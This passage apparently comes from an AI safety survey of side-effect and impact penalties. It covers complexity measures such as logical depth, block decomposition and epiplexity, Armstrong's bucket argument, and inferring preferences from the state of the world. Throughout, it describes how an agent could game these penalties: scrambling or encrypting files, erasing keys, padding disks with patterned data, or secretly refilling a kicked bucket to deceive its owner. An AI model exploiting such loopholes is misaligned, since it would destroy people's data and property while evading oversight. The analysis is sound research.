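A compressed file is a short program for the original, so the time it takes to decompress might indicate logical depth. Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel tested this in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010), using 56 black-and-white images of 600 × 600 pixels. They compressed each image as a PNG file and used two programs to shrink the files by another 10 to 20%. They timed the decompression of each image at least 30 times, with the images in a different random order each time, after clearing the memory cache and switching off background services.

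The images fell into eight groups with clearly different decompression times. Microprocessors, faces, cities and fractals were among the slowest to decompress. A random image was among the fastest, like the plain ones, even though its compressed file was among the largest. Compressed size and decompression time had no significant correlation, so decompression time adds information that compressed size doesn't provide.

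It is doubtful that decompression time adds information about depth. The slowest image took only 2.46 times as long to decompress as the fastest. On the logarithmic scale of a depth penalty, that is a range of 1.3 bits, whereas a fall from 10^20 steps to 10^7 counts for 43 bits. A PNG decoder does a limited amount of work for each pixel, so it can't take very long over any image, however deep. Compressing an image also doesn't rule out a faster program of nearly minimal length, so decompression time isn't necessarily the lower limit on depth that Zenil and colleagues call it.

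The low rank of random images also depends on the compressor. In a control experiment with a toy program that only shortened runs of identical pixels, noise took the longest to decompress, and each white block of 2,000 pixels the researchers inserted cut decompression time by 0.00356 seconds. The ranking's agreement with intuition isn't strong evidence either, because the researchers picked the images by hand to cover a range of apparent complexity and then judged the ranking by eye.

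The method needs a digital copy of the object and takes a few seconds of computing. An agent could game it by looking for images whose compressed files trigger slow steps in the decoder. If the agent had access to the same computer, it could also distort the measurement by running other processes, which were a major source of error even without an adversary.

### Running trillions of small programs

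Compressors are of little use for very short strings, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes. The coding theorem method avoids them. It relies on a theorem of Leonid Levin, which states that K(x) equals −log₂ P(x) up to a constant, where P(x) is again the chance that a random program outputs x. The method estimates P(x) by running a huge number of small Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, and counting how many output x:

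CTM(x) = −log₂(machines that output x / machines run).

From the same runs, we can estimate depth as the running time of the smallest machine that outputs x. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, used about 2.8 trillion machines with five internal states. They applied both estimates to records of how ants communicate, fruit flies fly and rats compete. The estimates agreed with the published findings, for example that flies behave non-randomly even without external stimuli. Shannon entropy and compression captured those findings less well. But no five-state machine that halts runs for more than 47,176,870 steps, so depth estimates from these runs cannot exceed that number.

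For longer strings, the block decomposition method cuts the string into blocks and adds up their values:

BDM(x) = Σ_i (CTM(x_i) + log₂ n_i),

where the sum covers each distinct block x_i once and n_i is the number of times it occurs.

Vitányi objects that the constant in Levin's theorem is far larger than 100 bits, while the experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits, so the constant probably swamps the result. He adds that the theorem requires an "optimal" machine, and that a universal machine need not be optimal. For instance, a machine that accepts only programs written twice in a row is still universal, but it doubles every complexity. He concludes that the method is suggestive but cannot be proved correct.

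Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, replies that the method doesn't claim to prove that the machine is optimal or the constant small. He argues that its value is an empirical matter, and that different kinds of small machine rank the most common short strings similarly. He adds that compressors have a similar constant and are unreliable below about 1,000 bits. In his view, common compressors mostly count repetitions and can't detect that 123456… comes from a simple rule, whereas a search through programs can. The agreement between machines is evidence that the rankings aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the rankings match K. It also concerns short strings, and the things an agent might destroy are rarely only a few bits long.

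Block decomposition has a more serious problem for longer strings, because the formula ignores the order of the blocks. Shuffling the novel in blocks of 12 bits, or one and a half characters, turns the text into gibberish but leaves the score unchanged. An agent that knew the formula could scramble every file on a disk this way without a penalty. The score also grows too slowly as strings get longer. There are only 4,096 different 12-bit blocks, so if none has a CTM above 40 bits, 8 million random bits score less than 200,000.

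The method needs a string of bits and a table of CTM values. Building the table takes trillions of runs, some of them on supercomputers, but looking up a block afterwards takes almost no computation.

### Measuring how much there is to predict

Shalizi proposes measuring how much information about the past helps to predict the future, instead of describing single objects exactly. He argues that much of any particular record is noise, which is easy to describe statistically. The amount of useful information is zero for a sequence of coin tosses and log₂ p bits for a sequence that repeats every p steps, since that is enough to identify the next step.

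Shalizi is not satisfied with minimum description length, the usual statistical substitute for sophistication. It is the length of the shortest two-part description whose model comes from an agreed list. He notes that the result depends on how the designer encodes the models, and that a malicious designer could give any one data set a score of a single bit. An agent with influence over the list could do the same.

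Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, apply prediction to systems that extend through space. A cell's past light cone is all the earlier cells that could have influenced it, and its future light cone is all the later cells it could influence. Two pasts belong to the same group, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for the future. The light-cone complexity C is the average number of bits needed to specify a cell's causal state. C is zero both when the system is the same at every place and time and when every value is independent of every other.

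To estimate C, their algorithm takes the observed pasts one at a time and uses a standard statistical test to compare the futures that followed each one with those of the existing groups. If no group matches, it starts a new one.

They tested it on a grid of 300 × 300 cells with four colours in a fixed cycle. A cell moves to the next colour when at least T of its neighbours have that colour. They ran 30 simulations for each T from 1 to 4, starting from random colours and using light cones of one step in each direction. In every case C rose and levelled off. It ended highest for T = 2, which produces rotating spirals, followed by the turbulent waves of T = 3, the frozen blocks of colour of T = 4 and the local flickering of T = 1. They had expected this order from watching the patterns, except that they couldn't tell by eye whether T = 4 or T = 1 was more organised.

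The method needs a record of the system over time rather than a single snapshot, and the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the length of the light cones. A past light cone of one step covers nine cells, which can be coloured in 4^9, or about 260,000, ways. A past light cone of two steps covers 34 cells, which can be coloured in about 3 × 10^20 ways.

Slow systems cause a different problem, because their light-cone complexity can be high even when they contain only random detail. Aaronson and colleagues describe fully mixed coffee in which only one particle moves at each step. Almost nothing changes, so the past predicts the future very well and the complexity is high. A file on a disk is the extreme case, since its bits don't change at all. Random bits take more information to specify than the partly predictable bits of a novel, so light-cone complexity would rise if the agent overwrote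 the novel with noise. An agent could also offset the drop in measured complexity from real losses by showing rotating spirals on a screen.

For text, it makes more sense to treat character order as time and measure how much the earlier part helps predict the rest. Random noise and a string of zeros then both score zero. But one novel is a small sample. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 27,000 possible three-character sequences, and a novel of a million characters contains each about 37 times on average. There are 24 million possible five-character sequences, far more than the novel could contain. An estimate from counts alone can therefore capture spelling but not plot, and a random text with the same three-character statistics would score as high as the novel.

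The table applies four of the estimators to the changes to the text, with a penalty for losses only.

| Test change | Smoothing and compression | Block decomposition | Light cones, file on a disk | Prediction along the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Text to random bits | none | none | none | full |
| 5. Text to zeros | none | full | full | full |
| 6. Text encrypted, key kept | none | none | none | full |
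| 6. Text encrypted, key erased | none | none | none | full |
| 7. Text replaced | none | almost none | almost none | almost none |

Prediction along the text gives the results closest to common sense. But a practical predictor cannot distinguish an encrypted novel from noise, whereas logical depth and sophistication hardly change under encryption. An agent that encrypts a novel therefore receives the full penalty, even if it keeps the key and can restore the text in a second. Giving the predictor the key would fix this, so the amount of structure in a file depends on who is reading it and what they can compute. Epiplexity, a measure from 2026, includes this dependence in its definition.

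## Structure as seen by an observer with limited computing power

If an agent encrypts the only copy of the novel and erases the 256-bit key, nobody will read the book again. But K(before|after) is only a few thousand bits, because a short program can restore the text by trying every key until the output reads as English. The program won't stop at a wrong key, because there are only 2^256 keys and far fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 strings of 8 million bits look like a novel.

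There are about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would need 4 × 10^51 years to try them all, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Logical depth hardly changes either, because it allows for programs that contain the right key by chance. The agent has done almost no damage by these measures, but the loss is total for anyone who has to act in the world. A damage measure therefore needs a limit on computing time.

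### Why a time limit on the program is not enough

The simplest approach is to limit the running time of the program that restores the text. The time-bounded conditional complexity K^t(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x from y within t steps. This measure can capture the loss when an agent deletes the result of a long computation but keeps the input. If the result took a year to compute, K(before|after) is near zero, but K^t(before|after) can be large when t allows only a day of computation. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) uses functions that take time T to compute and whose output has a high K^t given the input when t is much smaller than T.

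The limit doesn't help with the lost key. A program that contains the right key is only 256 bits longer than the decryption routine and runs in about a second, but finding that program is hard. *The program is still there* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, assuming the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which modern encryption depends on. Under that assumption, fast programs of about √N bits can produce certain strings of N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits that does so. For a file as long as the novel, these program lengths would be about 2,800 bits and 4 million bits.

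Calculating K^t is hard for the same reason. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem by Liu and Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if every fast algorithm for K^t computes it incorrectly for a noticeable share of strings.

For the lost key to count as a loss, the measure has to fix the restoring program before anyone draws the key.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure that can do this. It applies to a random variable X, such as a file drawn from some source, and not to one fixed string. They allow only models that run within T steps. A model is a program P that can calculate the probability P(x) of any given string x in that time, and can also turn coin tosses into samples with those probabilities. The best model minimises

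|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E averages over X. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of the best model. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term, the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with that model. S_T is the structure that an observer with T steps can extract, and H_T is whatever still looks random to that observer.

Epiplexity uses a two-part description, as sophistication does, but adds a time limit. Finzi and colleagues show that replacing K with K^t in the definition of sophistication doesn't work. Sophistication requires a model that halts on every input, which excludes a general interpreter that runs whatever program it receives as the second part. With a time limit, the interpreter can cut off every program when its time is up, so it always halts. This one small model then fits every string, and no string counts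 as sophisticated. Epiplexity avoids this particular problem because its models must calculate probabilities quickly. To find the chance that a random program outputs x, the interpreter would have to run far too many programs to finish in time.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a repeating pattern has little of either. The time limit matters for pseudorandom data. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits to n = 8 million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, and K is only slightly higher. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output has a time-bounded entropy of almost n bits and an epiplexity close to a constant.

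1. Take any fast model P and ask whether it encodes a string in n − t bits or fewer. This question is itself a fast test.
2. The probabilities that P assigns add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings have such short codes. A string of coin tosses passes the test with a chance of at most 2^(−t).
3. The generator's output can pass with a chance of at most 2^(−t) + ε, where ε is the tiny advantage that the generator's security permits. Otherwise the test would tell the output from coin tosses.
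4. Adding up these chances for every t from 1 to n shows that P saves only about 1 + nε bits on average. H_T is therefore almost n.
5. The model that treats all strings as equally likely gives a total of n + c bits, where c is a small constant. The best total can't exceed this, so S_T is at most about c + nε.

The same reasoning covers a novel encrypted with a secure cipher and an unknown random key, because fast tests can't distinguish the ciphertext from coin tosses either. If the key is stored next to the file, a fast model can decrypt the text first, and the epiplexity is roughly that of the novel plus the decryption routine. This requires averaging over keys, because if X always used the same key, the best model could contain it, and erasing the key would again count as almost no loss.

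### Estimating epiplexity by training networks

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. Counting every bit of a network's weights would greatly overstate the program's length, so they count the bits needed to repeat the training that produced the weights.

Their cruder estimate, based on prequential coding, needs only the losses recorded during an ordinary training run. The loss on a piece of data is the number of bits the network needs to encode it. For each piece, they subtract the finished network's loss from the loss when the network first encountered it, then add up the differences. The total is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per character to 2 over a million characters, the estimate is 1.5 million bits. The estimate is close to zero for random noise, because the loss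 never falls, and for a string of zeros, because it falls almost at once. The method is a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper limit from another and doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length runs within the time limit.

Requential coding produces an actual program. A "teacher" network learns from the real data, and a "student" network learns from samples that the teacher generates. The code for the student has to specify those samples, which takes few bits when the student's predictions are close to the teacher's. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), the method takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training if both networks have the same design. In experiments by Finzi and colleagues, it was typically 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding. The prequential estimates were usually several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods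 ranked datasets similarly.

### Structure from simple rules

Sophistication and epiplexity differ most on data from simple deterministic processes. Finzi and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells from the row 48 steps earlier.

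| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | complex, partly predictable | medium | high |

All three rules are equally short programs, so given the starting row, K and sophistication are tiny in every case. But a network without enough computing power to apply rule 54 step by step has to learn which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide.

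A model may even need circuits that played no part in generating the data. In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The network had to infer the hidden cells from the results, which generating the data doesn't require. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells.

The argument that the whole world has little sophistication does not apply to epiplexity, because it relies on a program that runs through every possible history of the universe, and no observer with a realistic time limit can run that program. Finzi and colleagues accept that far simpler programs might describe natural data if computing power were unlimited, for instance by simulating the laws of physics, but they conclude that natural data have high epiplexity for all practical purposes.

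The paper proves only that some random variables have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, which for 8 million bits is on the order of 23 bits. The evidence for larger values comes from training runs. In runs with 5 billion tokens of each kind of data (a token here is one character or pixel) and a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks.

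### A penalty on lost epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data. Using it to penalize side effects is a new suggestion. The obvious penalty is max(S_T(s′) − S_T(s), 0), the epiplexity lost in the actual state s relative to the baseline s′. An alternative is the conditional epiplexity S_T(s′|s), the length of the best fast model for predicting the baseline given the actual state. For either penalty, the designer has to choose a source and treat each file as a random draw from it. The source could be "novels" or "novels encrypted with an unknown key", for example.

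| Test change | Lost sophistication | Lost epiplexity | Epiplexity of the baseline given the actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vase shattered | none | none | near 0 |
| 2. Deck reshuffled | none | none | near 0 |
| 3. Air stirred, recorded molecule by molecule | none | none | near 0 |
| 4. Text to random bits | full | full | full |
| 5. Text to zeros | full | full | full |
| 6. Text encrypted, key kept | almost none | almost none | near 0 |
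| 6. Text encrypted, key erased | almost none | full | full |
| 7. Text replaced | none | none | nearly full |

The conditional version matches common sense on everything except the vase, whose plain shape contains little to learn. For the air, the time limit sets the coarse-graining, so a designer doesn't have to choose it. Finzi and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, and asked it to predict the state so far ahead that knowing the starting point no longer helped. The network couldn't do this, but it learned the butterfly-shaped distribution of possible states. Similarly, the positions of stirred molecules count as randomness, and the structure that remains is their overall distribution.

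Lost epiplexity also grows with the size of the loss, unlike lost depth. Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for the epiplexity of D tokens of text when computing power isn't the limiting factor. The result is proportional to D^0.715 and is about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens. Burning half of a trillion-token library would lower its epiplexity by 39%, and removing one typical 250,000-token novel would lower it by about 16,000 bits. The formula can't score a novel on its own, because for so short a text it implies that a language model would predict worse than random guessing.

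Those 16,000 bits are under 1% of the novel's K of about 2 million. As with sophistication, most of the author's word choices count as randomness, so the first version of the penalty would let an agent overwrite the novel with a convincing imitation without being penalized.

The practical estimates would also miss some structure that the definition includes. A fast program can decrypt a file when it has the key, but a network trained on encrypted files and their keys would almost certainly not discover the cipher. An estimate from the network's loss curve would therefore count the novel as lost even if the agent had kept the key.

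Computing time is another obstacle. At 10^14 operations a second, 6 × 10^18 operations take about 17 hours, and an agent may need to compare thousands of possible actions. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data.

### Whose computing budget?

Suppose the agent encrypts the novel with a 40-bit key and erases the key. There are about 10^12 possible keys, so a computer that tests 10 million a second finds the right one within 31 hours. An observer with a week of computing time can therefore recover the novel, but one with only a minute almost certainly can't, so the novel is lost to that observer.

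If T is the agent's own computing budget, a powerful agent can scramble people's files without penalty as long as it could unscramble them itself, whether or not it ever does. If T is the computing power an ordinary person has, the agent can destroy without penalty anything whose structure only a larger computer could find. The chess experiments by Finzi and colleagues suggest that such structure exists. They wrote each game either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. The two orders had about the same epiplexity at small budgets, but the board-first order had more at larger ones, presumably because the network had to work out how the game had reached that position. Rewriting a file from board-first to moves-first order loses no information, but it would count as damage for the observer with the larger budget.

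How much structure an observer can find depends on its knowledge as well as its speed. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated market data can fall sharply once the observer receives the simulator's code. A designer would therefore have to specify what the observer already has, including every other copy, key and program in the world.

### When the agent grows stronger

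If T is tied to the agent's computing power, the penalty changes as the agent improves. With typical values for language models, Finzi and colleagues find that epiplexity grows roughly as T^0.19 while computing power is scarce. A thousandfold increase in computing power would multiply the epiplexity of the same files by about 3.7, so a penalty weight that suited the weaker agent might stop the stronger one from doing its task.

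Epiplexity can also fall suddenly as the computing budget grows. In one experiment, networks predicted 64 steps of rule 54, either in a single jump or in 16 stages of four steps. At small computing budgets, the single-jump networks gave the shorter description, and epiplexity rose with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, the staged networks gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think the staged networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. They consider such drops uncommon for natural data at realistic budgets. But if an agent became capable enough to simulate some part of the world from simple rules, the penalty for destroying that part could nearly vanish.

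Keeping T fixed leaves a different loophole, because a strong agent can use little computation to produce data with a lot of structure for a weaker observer. If the penalty depends on the total epiplexity of a disk, the agent could delete the novel and fill the space with rows from rule 54. The conditional version prevents this, because the new patterns don't help predict the missing text.

### Learnable structure and structure worth keeping

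Several experiments support the idea that epiplexity measures something useful to a learner. In the chess study, networks trained on the order with higher epiplexity were better at judging who was ahead, though no better at solving puzzles. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained separate networks on five kinds of text. Across the five, epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven other tasks, though this is based on only five data points.

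Training data can also be judged by results on a chosen task. In *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates artificial data. After each rewrite, a network trains on the new data and then on the real task, and the rewrite is kept only if the network does at least as well as the best network so far. This score requires a chosen task, whereas epiplexity doesn't. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is relevant to any particular task.

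Su and colleagues also tested maximising an estimate of epiplexity, by rewarding one network for writing text that raised the estimated epiplexity of another network's training data. The second network became worse at predicting real web text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 24.7 to 27.4, compared with 26.6 when the text came from an untrained copy of the first network. Other rewards did more harm. One that favoured predictable text made the first network repeat itself, and one based only on the latest batch pushed its output towards noise. A penalty on losses of epiplexity wouldn't reward an agent for writing such text, but the agent would still look for actions whose damage the estimate doesn't capture.

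Even a perfect estimate of epiplexity would not show how valuable the data is. Finzi and colleagues write that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". One of their examples of data with almost nothing to learn is a configuration file of random access keys. An agent could delete a hospital's keys and lock the staff out of their records without incurring a penalty for the keys themselves. But it would incur a large penalty for deleting a disk of rule 54 patterns, which anyone could replace with equally good ones in seconds.

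## Whether damage can be defined without human preferences

None of the complexity measures protects everything that people value. Perhaps researchers haven't found the right measure yet, or perhaps no measure can succeed without information about what people want. The usual argument for the second view is a thought experiment about a bucket of water.

### The bucket

In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and the fastest route is to run through the pool and kick the bucket in. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If it is ordinary water, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath someone's adored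 husband took before he died, nothing can restore it.

The argument has five steps.

1. In exact detail, almost every action is irreversible, because nobody can put every molecule back.
2. When people call an action reversible, they therefore mean that someone can return the world to a state so similar that they don't care about the difference.
3. Which states are similar enough depends on what people care about. For the three buckets, this is the rough quantity of water, the balance of salts and the molecules themselves.
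4. The robot can't play safe by treating every bucket as a keepsake. For any action, some conceivable utility function counts the result as a huge and irreparable loss, so a robot that avoided all such losses would do nothing.
5. The robot must therefore be willing to kick the bucket when people don't care about its contents and kicking it is worthwhile. Both conditions are human value judgements, so a measure of impact has to include some human preferences.

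Step 4 is the easiest to doubt, since a robot at a real pool could walk around the bucket. Armstrong grants this, but the detour also changes something, such as the grass beside the pool, and someone could treasure that grass.

### What a complexity measure could detect

If all three buckets contain water of the same composition, a deviation measure that depends only on the bucket must give all three the same score.

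Most of the complexity measures give a score of about zero, because a random arrangement of molecules is shallow and has little sophistication or epiplexity. Even the industrial recipe takes only about 100 bits in total to specify ten concentrations to three digits each. By contrast, K(before|after) on a record of every molecule is enormous for all three buckets, since 10 litres of water contain about 3 × 10^26 molecules.

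The keepsake is an especially hard case because its owner values the water's history. If the robot refilled the bucket and matched the salts, no ordinary test could distinguish the new water from the old. Logical depth excludes an object's actual history by design, so the replacement would have the same logical depth. Thermodynamic depth includes that history, but ordinary water has one too, so a long history doesn't set the keepsake apart.

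A measure of the whole world can use more information, because the three cases differ in the widow's memories, the label on the bucket and whether a factory is waiting for its delivery. But the kick leaves the widow's memories intact and changes what she does and feels afterwards. Depth relative to what is left would count that change much as it counts the effects of a harmless chance remark. The amount of changed structure doesn't show that grief is worse than a change of career.

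### Replies to the argument

Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, replied in the comments on Armstrong's post that the post sets the wrong goal. In his view, the agent has to avoid taking away people's power, so that they can still get it to do what they want, and doesn't have to work out what it means to affect them as little as possible. He also expected his method to make the robot walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change the attainable value of most goals. Armstrong answered that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, and that a random set of utility functions may or may not include some that care about salts or molecules, so the robot could either avoid the bucket when it should kick it or kick it when it shouldn't.

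Krakovna then restated Armstrong's point as a dilemma. If the designer uses human preferences to choose the auxiliary goals, Turner and Armstrong agree. If not, nothing guarantees that the agent's description of the world includes what people care about, and the penalty for kicking a treasured bucket may be the same as for a worthless one. Turner called this a cogent summary but said a deeper disagreement remained about what an impact measure has to achieve.

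Turner's reply is strongest for catastrophes. An agent that seizes the power grid makes almost any human goal harder to achieve, and a designer can see that while knowing very little about people. But a widow who has lost her husband's bathwater can still vote, earn a living and give the robot orders. Protecting people's power therefore doesn't determine which smaller losses count as damage.

It also matters whether the agent protects what people can actually achieve or what they believe they can achieve. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* pointed out that an agent that protects beliefs would be rewarded for deception. The robot could kick over the bucket and secretly refill it, leaving the widow's beliefs unchanged. Turner agreed that the formulas are not ready to serve as an explicit objective, and said that his method is meant only to discourage catastrophic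 loss of human power.

Michael Cohen argued that attainable utility, without any information about preferences, might distinguish kicking over a bucket of an expensive salt mixture from kicking over a bucket of tap water. He thought that, for most utility functions, a bucket refilled with the same contents is about as good as the original. Kicking it over then lowers attainable utility by roughly the cost of replacing the contents, which is high for the mixture and low for tap water. If the mixture has few uses, losing it hinders fewer goals.

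Cohen's suggestion handles the industrial bucket well but fails on the keepsake bathwater. No one can replace that water at any price, yet hardly any utility functions assign value to it, so the penalty stays small. The suggestion also depends on what "most utility functions" means. If the state includes every molecule and each function assigns random values to states, most functions assign different values to the new water and the old.

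Donald Hobson proposed looking at predictable consequences instead. Suppose the water will later go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are wrong. It looks the same as water in an ordinary bucket, but its future is very different. Hobson would compare only quantities that help to predict what happens next. The average speed of the sand in a shaken box is such a quantity, while a scrambled code calculated from one atom's position is not. The robot has an hour to act and another hour in which it could undo the action. The action counts as reversible if the robot could bring all the predictive quantities back to roughly the values they would have had if it had not acted.

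A simpler version of his rule forbids the robot from affecting large amounts of energy in a predictable direction. The robot could then reshuffle a shuffled deck and ignore its accidental effects on the weather, but it couldn't twitch its elbow in the exact way that would cause a hurricane.

Armstrong replied that human ideas of similarity don't follow physical ones. Someone who needs any liquid will accept purple-tinted alcohol, but the widow will accept no substitute. Energy is also a poor measure of loss, since heating a 150-litre bath by 30 degrees takes about 19 megajoules, roughly three times what a 400-gram manuscript releases when it burns. Hobson called his proposal a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if nothing of the kind worked.

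### Weights on states

Krakovna's own answer to Armstrong was to let in a small amount of preference information. She would use the weight of the whole penalty, β, to compare the bucket with the task. If the robot has to put out a fire across the pool, a low β lets it take the direct route. To represent how much the contents matter in themselves, she would put weights on the states or goals that the measure protects. Lindner and colleagues write penalties of this kind as

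d = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s)).

Here V_x(s) is the value of state s by some standard x, such as how easily the agent can reach a particular state, and w_x is the weight of that standard. The function f may count only losses.

Suppose the bucket can hold its original water, hold pool water or be empty. Before the kick, the robot can bring about all three states. Afterwards it can bring about only the last two, so the penalty is the weight on the original water. Let this weight be 0.01 for ordinary water, 1 for the industrial mixture and 100 for the keepsake. If β is 1 and the shortcut is worth 0.5 in reward, the robot kicks only the ordinary bucket. If reaching a fire sooner made the shortcut worth 50, it would also kick the industrial one. A drawback of lowering β is that it also reduces the penalty for destroying everything else in the robot's path.

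Armstrong said that he and Krakovna were then in full agreement. He holds that low impact requires some human preferences but not all, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact. For example, two critics may disagree about whether a novel is good and still agree that burning the only copy is serious.

| Approach | Ordinary water | Industrial mixture | Keepsake |
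|---|---|---|---|
| Lost depth, sophistication or epiplexity of the bucket | about none | about none | about none |
| K(before given after), molecule by molecule | huge | huge | huge |
| Replacement cost across most goals | low | high | low |
| Predictable later consequences | low | high if the process fails | low |
| Weights on states | low | depends on the weight | depends on the weight |

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna said that a value-agnostic measure, one that ignores what people want, probably can't be useful. She noted that Rohin Shah had made the same point. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. She also thought that a measure needn't be value-agnostic, because preferences can enter through the weights or through the way the agent describes the world. Krakovna tentatively suggested that such a measure would still have an advantage over teaching the agent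 human values in general, because a separate term for low impact would make the reward function easier for people to interpret.

Whether the weights require less information is an open question. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who must specify values for the whole range of possible states can get them wrong, just as with an ordinary reward function. The effects of the task itself also need weights. Arbital gives the example of an AI that paints every car pink. It is fine if people gasp when they see their cars, but if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, it may also consume bystanders. Arbital notes that the boundary between acceptable and bad consequences depends on human values. It suggests that an impact measure could still help by listing a plan's largest effects for human operators to check.

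### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

Krakovna expected that an agent could infer the weights from the starting state without asking anyone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues developed a method for this in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). People have usually lived in a place for a long time before a robot arrives, so the state of the place already reflects what they want. Suppose that someone who didn't care about a vase would break it on one in ten trips across the room. After 50 trips, the vase would have only about a 0.5% chance of still being whole. So if the robot finds it whole, the occupant probably does care.

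The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works as follows.

1. Describe each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assume that the occupant, Alice, values states according to a weighted sum of these features. The weights θ are unknown.
2. Assume that Alice has acted for T steps and usually chose actions that served her well. She acts almost at random when the options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best one when it is much better.
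3. For any θ, calculate the chance that such a person would leave the world in the state s_0 that the robot finds. This is p(s_0|θ) = Σ_τ p(τ|θ), where the sum covers every history τ of T steps that ends in s_0.
4. Find the θ that best explains s_0, taking into account a prior on the weights.
5. Add the inferred reward to the reward for the robot's task.

Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in gridworlds: the task reward alone, a penalty on changes to the features, and relative reachability. They tuned the balance between task and penalty for every method.

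| Test | Task reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Apples to harvest, but no task reward | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the task reward includes keeping it running | passes | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | passes |
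| Train needs a battery, and the task reward omits this | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The penalty on changed features made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery tests, the robot found that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and inferred that Alice wanted a working train and was willing to use up batteries. Both penalties instead treated using a battery as a side effect.

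The last test shows the method's main weakness. Alice had never gone near the vase, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the fact that it was intact, and walked through it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and then avoided it. The robot also infers preferences less accurately if it assumes Alice has been acting for less time than she has. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone but underestimates how much she wants things like apples.

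People also want some things that their actions didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which is there despite human activity, so the method would not infer that anyone wants it. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* that if someone has been too busy to clean, his messy room doesn't show how tidy he would like it to be. They add that a real environment results from many people acting under constraints they impose on one another, while the method assumes a single person.

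Their paper extends the method to simulated robots by training neural networks to reconstruct likely past actions step by step. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the system learned to balance fairly well. A much simpler method rewarded the agent for staying close to the features of the observed state. Given one snapshot of running backwards, it scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for the full method, but at balancing a pendulum it scored 6, compared with 303. Resemblance to the present state is therefore a good guide to what people want in some tasks but useless in others.

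The agent still needs suitable features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues explain that an agent that tried to learn them from the same single state might conclude that this exact state is good and every other state is worthless, which would amount to penalising all change. They trained a separate network to find features in the robot simulations but used the hand-written features for the gridworlds. Cohen suggested during the bucket discussion that an agent might look for features that people seem to optimise in simple ways.

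### Order as evidence

Logical depth and the method of Shah and colleagues both work backwards from an object to its probable history, but depth measures how much computation that history required, while the method infers what the people in it must have wanted. A plain vase is shallow, so no complexity measure penalises breaking it, but an intact vase in a busy room is good evidence that someone has been careful. A random access key can also be evidence of care if its owner has copied it to three places and locked one copy in a safe. But an elaborate frost pattern on a window is not evidence of anyone's wishes, because it would have formed whatever people wanted.

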